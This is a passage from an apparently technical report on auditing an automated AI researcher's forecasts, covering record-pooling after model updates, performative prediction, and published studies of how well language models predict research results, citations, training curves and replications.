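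After an update, the auditor can restart the record, pool all versions, or use a weighted average. Suppose the old version completed 100 projects, success rates are around 60 percent, and consecutive versions typically differ by 10 percentage points in either direction. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, when estimating the new version's success rate.

| Projects by the new version | Restart | Pool all projects equally | Best weighted average |
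|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| 60 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Pooling is better at first because the new version has so few results, and restarting is better later because the old results describe a different system. The best weight on the new version's own record is

(d² + σ²/m) / (d² + σ²/m + σ²/n)

where d is the typical difference between versions, σ² is the variance of a single outcome (0.24 here), and m and n are the numbers of old and new projects. With 20 new projects, the weight is about one half. The weak point is d, which the auditor has to estimate from a handful of past updates.

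For the tests, restarting the record is safer, because a pooled record can hide two versions with opposite biases. But a version that lasts for only 50 projects never reaches the 150 needed to reliably detect a fall from 60 to 50 percent, even against a fixed claim. The auditor can get more data by asking the new version to forecast old projects with known outcomes, but this works only if the new version didn't learn those outcomes in training. Paleka and colleagues report that, with a suitable prompt, a version of GPT-4o with an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a meeting that November, though they couldn't rule out a guess. They treat a model's release date as the only safe limit, because most providers don't change a model's weights after release. A cleaner method is to have both versions forecast every new project for a while. The extra forecasts take little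 compute, and they provide losses for both versions on the same events, as the fluctuation test requires.

### Choices that change the field

A researcher's choices can also change which projects succeed. An automated researcher that runs hundreds of experiments on one promising method may use up the easy improvements, which makes its forecast that the method is promising false. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), economists were writing about forecasts that alter what they predict by 1928. The modern framework comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which treats the distribution of outcomes as a function of the model in use.

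In this framework, a performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

Suppose a field's success rate is 90 percent minus half of the researcher's forecast, because a higher forecast leads to more projects and leaves fewer good ideas. The stable forecast is 60 percent, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A researcher who starts at 90 percent and resets the forecast each quarter to the latest success rate will next forecast 45, 68, 56, 62 and 59 percent, approaching 60 percent. The forecast losses are high at first and then settle, so a breakdown test with a baseline from the later quarters can work normally.

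This convergence depends on how strongly the field reacts. Valdrighi and colleagues restate the theorem that retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β measures how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. For the squared error of a single probability, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1 to meet the condition, and it is 0.5 in the example. If the success rate were instead 1.32 minus 1.2 times the forecast, capped at 100 percent, the stable forecast would still be 60 percent, but retraining would move away from it. Starting from 70 percent, the next forecasts would be 48, 74, 43 and 81 percent, and they would eventually alternate between 12 and 100 percent.

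Using a longer record solves the problem in this case. If the researcher forecast the average of all past success rates instead of the latest one, the forecasts would go from 70 to 48, 61 and 60 percent. When no single model settles down, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a weaker idea of stability for a mixture of models, such as a random pick from past versions of a researcher's model. The mixture is approximately stable if no fixed model would do much better on the data that the mixture produces.

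A stable forecaster isn't necessarily a good researcher. Suppose a new field needs tools that don't exist yet. If the researcher forecasts a success rate below 40 percent, it doesn't build them, and 10 percent of its projects there succeed. If it forecasts a higher rate, it builds them, and 70 percent succeed. Forecasts of 10 and 70 percent are both stable and perfectly calibrated. The 10 percent forecast has the lower Brier loss, 0.09 against 0.21, so the performatively optimal forecast leaves the field undeveloped.

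When the researcher can influence outcomes in its field, a breakdown test checks the researcher and its effect on the field together, under one policy for choosing projects. If the researcher doubles its number of experiments, the old baseline describes conditions that no longer exist, and the auditor should restart the record as it would after a model update. To find out whether the researcher caused a decline, the auditor can keep it away from a few randomly chosen topics, have somebody else run a steady number of projects there, and compare success rates with those in the other topics. If the rates fall in both groups, the researcher probably isn't the cause.

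## How well automated predictions of research results have held up

Several groups have measured how often AI systems predict research results correctly, mostly using results that already existed at the time of the prediction. A language model may have read those results during training, so a right answer could come from memory. Results that appeared after the training data ended avoid this problem. Lower accuracy on these than on earlier results is the nearest equivalent of a forecast breakdown.

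### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict which of two methods from an AI conference paper did better on most of that paper's benchmarks. The model saw descriptions of the methods without the results. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from before June 2024, when its training data ended, and let it search only papers from before that date. The system was right on 77 percent of 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the cutoff.

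A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation. Guessing at random separately for each order would score 25 percent on average, while guessing once and keeping the same idea for both orders would score 50 percent. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51 percent. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which is true only if the guesser keeps the same idea in both orders.

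Wen and colleagues compared the system with people on only 45 pairs. They recruited 25 researchers in language processing and assigned five to each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the system on 29 (64.4 percent). If the two were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, a gap at least that large would occur about 14 percent of the time. The best expert on each topic averaged 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so luck inflates the figure.

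Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs from projects that had never been online, each comparing a new prompting idea with its baseline. The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6 percent. If its true accuracy were still 77 percent, it would get 21 or fewer right about 6 percent of the time, so the result suggests a fall but just misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Prompting may also be a harder topic to predict, which could explain the lower accuracy.

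A smaller model did as well in Mule and colleagues' *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, scoring answers in the same strict way. It was right on 77.1 percent of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. The test ideas were absent from the fine-tuning data but came from the same years, so this result doesn't show how well the model would predict later research.

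The second test set had 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards outside language processing, using papers from 2024 onwards. The trained model's accuracy fell 31 points to 45.7 percent. GPT-5's accuracy fell 15 points, from 61.1 to 46.0 percent, although nobody had fine-tuned it on the leaderboards, so the new pairs were probably harder for any model. The difference suggests that about half of the trained model's loss came from relying on patterns that didn't hold in the new test set.

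Pairs from the same leaderboard share ideas, so 705 pairs hold much less information than 705 independent results. Even if each leaderboard counted as a single result, the fall in accuracy would be about four standard errors, treating the original accuracy as exact. But the field, the dates and the difficulty all changed at the same time. The second test set included pairs with nearly equal scores, which the first had left out.

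### Predicting citations

The clearest comparison between earlier and later results is for citation predictions. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would be cited more. They trained the models on 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024, then tested them on 1,000 pairs from the same period and 904 pairs from 2025.

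These two test sets are enough to calculate a breakdown statistic. The error rate on the older pairs is the baseline, and the extra errors on the 2025 pairs are the surprise loss. Because the baseline comes from a separate test set, it needs no correction for overfitting. The last column below gives the fixed-scheme statistic, calculated from the published accuracies as if the pairs were independent. The usual alarm threshold is 1.645.

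| Trained model | Papers up to 2024 | 2025 papers | Change in the untrained version (points) | Breakdown statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 61.9% | 66.3% | +18.0 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 72.8% | 65.9% | −2.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 76.6% | 68.8% | −3.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 79.9% | 72.5% | −2.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81.5% | 73.9% | −4.2 | 4.0 |
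| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.9% | 58.7% | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.3% | 80.9% | +6.6 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 82.7% | 83.1% | +2.0 | −0.2 |

Four of the eight models became clearly less accurate, each by 7 or 8 points. The untrained versions of those four also lost 2 to 4 points, so part of the drop is probably because the pairs were harder. The 2025 papers also had less time to collect citations, which may make the outcomes noisier. The largest Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell by 12 points in computer science and 14 in mathematics, but by less than 2 in physics.

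The Qwen3 models held up, possibly because their training data included some of the 2025 papers and early reactions to them. These versions date from July 2025, whereas Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before any of the 2025 papers existed. But this doesn't explain why Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, did no worse on the new papers than on the older ones. It was much less accurate to begin with, so its accuracy may have had little room to fall.

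Tong and colleagues also tested models on papers that appeared after each model's release. Trained models still beat untrained ones, which is good evidence that the training taught them something general. But this test compared trained and untrained models on the same papers, not one model on earlier and later papers, so it doesn't show whether the models' accuracy fell.

Comparisons with other companies' models are less informative. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the older pairs without special training, but OpenAI released it in 2026, so it could have learned which of the papers became well known. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger resource for such studies, built around 98,000 recent AI papers, and includes citation counts among the things to predict.

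### Predicting scores and training curves

A forecast of an experiment's score is closer to what an automated researcher needs than a forecast of its popularity. Jaffe and Sherburn drew 1,173 experiments from 120 research runs on tasks they have kept private, so no model could have read the results. Recent models have closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the estimated minimum error that chance allows. Their error is about 0.41 on the study's scale, compared with 0.56 for the better of two simple rules.

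Prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030, with a range from October 2029 to December 2031. This trend comes from comparing newer models with older ones on the same experiments, so it can't show whether any one model's predictions get worse as research moves on.

A researcher also has to decide whether to stop an experiment that is already running. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first 20 percent of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. They defined a forecast's skill as 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error from repeating the last observed value. A skill of 0.66, for example, means the forecast's error was about a third of the error from repeating that value.

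OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves, and the best curve-fitting method, which uses only the numbers, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. Most of the language models' advantage is therefore on curves whose early part is of little use for predicting the rest.

Skill fell sharply on runs that strangers had posted online, often with few logged points. The skill of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 dropped from 0.65 on the smooth curves to 0.31, so its error rose from 35 to 69 percent of the benchmark's. The drop was between settings, not over time, and Zhao and colleagues attribute it mainly to how little the logs recorded. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail. All of these runs were public, so some of the logs may have been in the models' training data.

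Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem in one small test by training a set of runs themselves. Two models read a description of a code change that took effect only after the part of the runs they could see, and they put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order. Picking whichever run was ahead was right 46 percent of the time. Because the 36 pairs came from a single set of related runs, they provide much less evidence than 36 independent results would.

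Past results can also improve later predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by a team from Amazon and several universities, uses more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of new experiments in the same setting by 0.27. The best improvement found in a fixed number of experiments was 15.8 percent larger, or 11.6 percent larger with knowledge from other settings. A forecaster that learns from its own log in this way resembles the recursive scheme and has the same risk of hiding a decline.

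### Knowing which predictions to trust

Predictions are much less accurate outside AI research. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models answered between 14 and 26 percent correctly, and human experts working in their own subfields answered about 20 percent correctly.

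Experts were right about 5 percent of the time on questions they rated impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they rated easiest to predict. Models were right about 20 percent of the time whatever confidence they reported. A laboratory that relied only on the most confident predictions would therefore gain a great deal from the experts' ratings and almost nothing from the models'. In Murphy's decomposition, the models' ratings have almost no resolution. However, the experts can have rated at most about a quarter of the questions easiest to predict, because their overall accuracy was 20 percent.

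The models did better on the questions that experts rated as predictable, so such ratings could help people decide which of a model's forecasts to use. Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts chosen by experts, which raised accuracy by about 3 points. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

Sehwag and colleagues chose the March 2025 date so that the models could not have seen the papers. But some models were released later, such as GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so some questions fail the stricter rule of counting only results published after a model's release. Any leakage would have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they are low. The study has no matching set of older questions, so it can't show whether scores fell over time. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) ties its questions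 to dated scientific events to separate knowing about a discovery from predicting one, and finds prediction harder.

### Predicting replications

A replication repeats a published study to see whether the effect appears again, which gives a forecaster a fairly clear outcome to predict. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes automated agents trained on 402 replications in the social and behavioural sciences. The researchers tested the agents in prediction markets with human participants, where traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. The markets covered 30 further replications whose outcomes were not yet public, which is a stronger safeguard against leaked answers than a training cutoff. However, a hit rate from 30 outcomes has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so a sample this small could separate 75 percent accuracy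 from guessing, but not from 65 percent.

An AI system should also have to beat simple alternatives. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares prediction markets with predictive power, a simple statistic, on 70 studies. Both tracked the outcomes well, but the markets were too optimistic about replication. The comparison regresses outcomes on forecasts, much as Mincer and Zarnowitz did for economic forecasters. Because it treats the 70 studies as one record, it would not show whether the markets' optimism faded as researchers learned how often replications fail.

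### Research projects judged by their authors

Predicting a result is only part of choosing research well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged that the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions.

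The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have known the answers. The graders understood the questions better than any outside reviewer, but they may have preferred work that resembled their own. With only two papers, the result fits a wide range of abilities, since an agent that succeeded on 78 percent of such projects would still fail both about 5 percent of the time. The study didn't ask the agents to state their chance of success, so it tests their research and not their forecasts.

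AI laboratories have much more data on their own systems, but they seldom publish forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. Anthropic compared next steps chosen by Claude with those chosen by its researchers. According to a summary on the news site gentic.news, the model came out ahead 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If both figures come from the 129 moments that Anthropic describes, the rise is about two standard errors. But nobody stated a probability in advance, so the comparison contains no forecast to check.

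Outside reviewers have found similar gaps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claims about automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. Such a survey could become a forecasting record if respondents gave probabilities for events that somebody later checked. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

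### Whether anyone has run the tests

None of these studies applies a breakdown test or a fluctuation test to an AI system's record of research predictions. Most score each model once on a fixed set of past results, so they have no dated sequence of losses to test. The citation breakdown statistics above come closest, but they treat all of 2025 as a single period.

Live forecasting contests produce dated records because they ask about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly tests models on new questions. In its first published results, expert human forecasters were significantly more accurate than the best model. According to Mule and colleagues, models have since approached the accuracy of human crowds. The forecasting site Metaculus has also run repeated tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters.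 A fluctuation test could use the tournament results directly if both sides answered the same questions. But the questions in these contests are mostly about politics, economics and other news, and SciPredict gives little reason to assume that skill at answering them carries over to predicting experiments.

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a design that suits these tests for forecasts of research. They gave models the papers a research community had published up to a given date, asked for up to five ideas it would pursue next, and compared the ideas with later papers. They did this 624 times across 52 topics, an average of 12 times per topic. That is too few for a fluctuation test on one topic, because a window of 30 percent would hold about four forecasts. An analyst could pool the topics by date, allowing for correlation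 between them.

The older Qwen2.5 models scored better than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored worse. Li and colleagues had the forecasts assessed without reference to the outcomes and found that Qwen2.5's were broader, which makes them easier to match with some later paper. They could not determine how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from this. A fluctuation test on these scores might therefore detect a change in how vaguely a model writes rather than how well it predicts.

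Researchers could also collect the forecasts that agents already make. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a version of Claude Opus 5, which they forced to keep thinking while experiments ran, commonly wrote down numerical predictions and stopping conditions before it saw the results. Each prediction has a time and an outcome, so a few months of logs would be enough for the tests if they also recorded when the model changed.

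Jaffe and Sherburn tested for a break in the progress of AI systems, not in forecast errors. They measured how much less computing each model needed than the best human expert to reach the same score. Using a Chow test for a break at an unknown date, they found one in the trend on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The measure doubled every 14 months before then and every 3 months afterwards.

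Extrapolating the old trend would have led to a forecast breakdown. It would have predicted growth by a factor of about 1.6 over the next nine months, while the new trend implies a factor of 8. Even the fastest growth consistent with the earlier data gives a factor of 2.6, which is still less than the 3.5 implied by the slowest growth consistent with the later data. A forecast of the models' final scores, regardless of computing, would not have broken down, because those scores doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no significant break.
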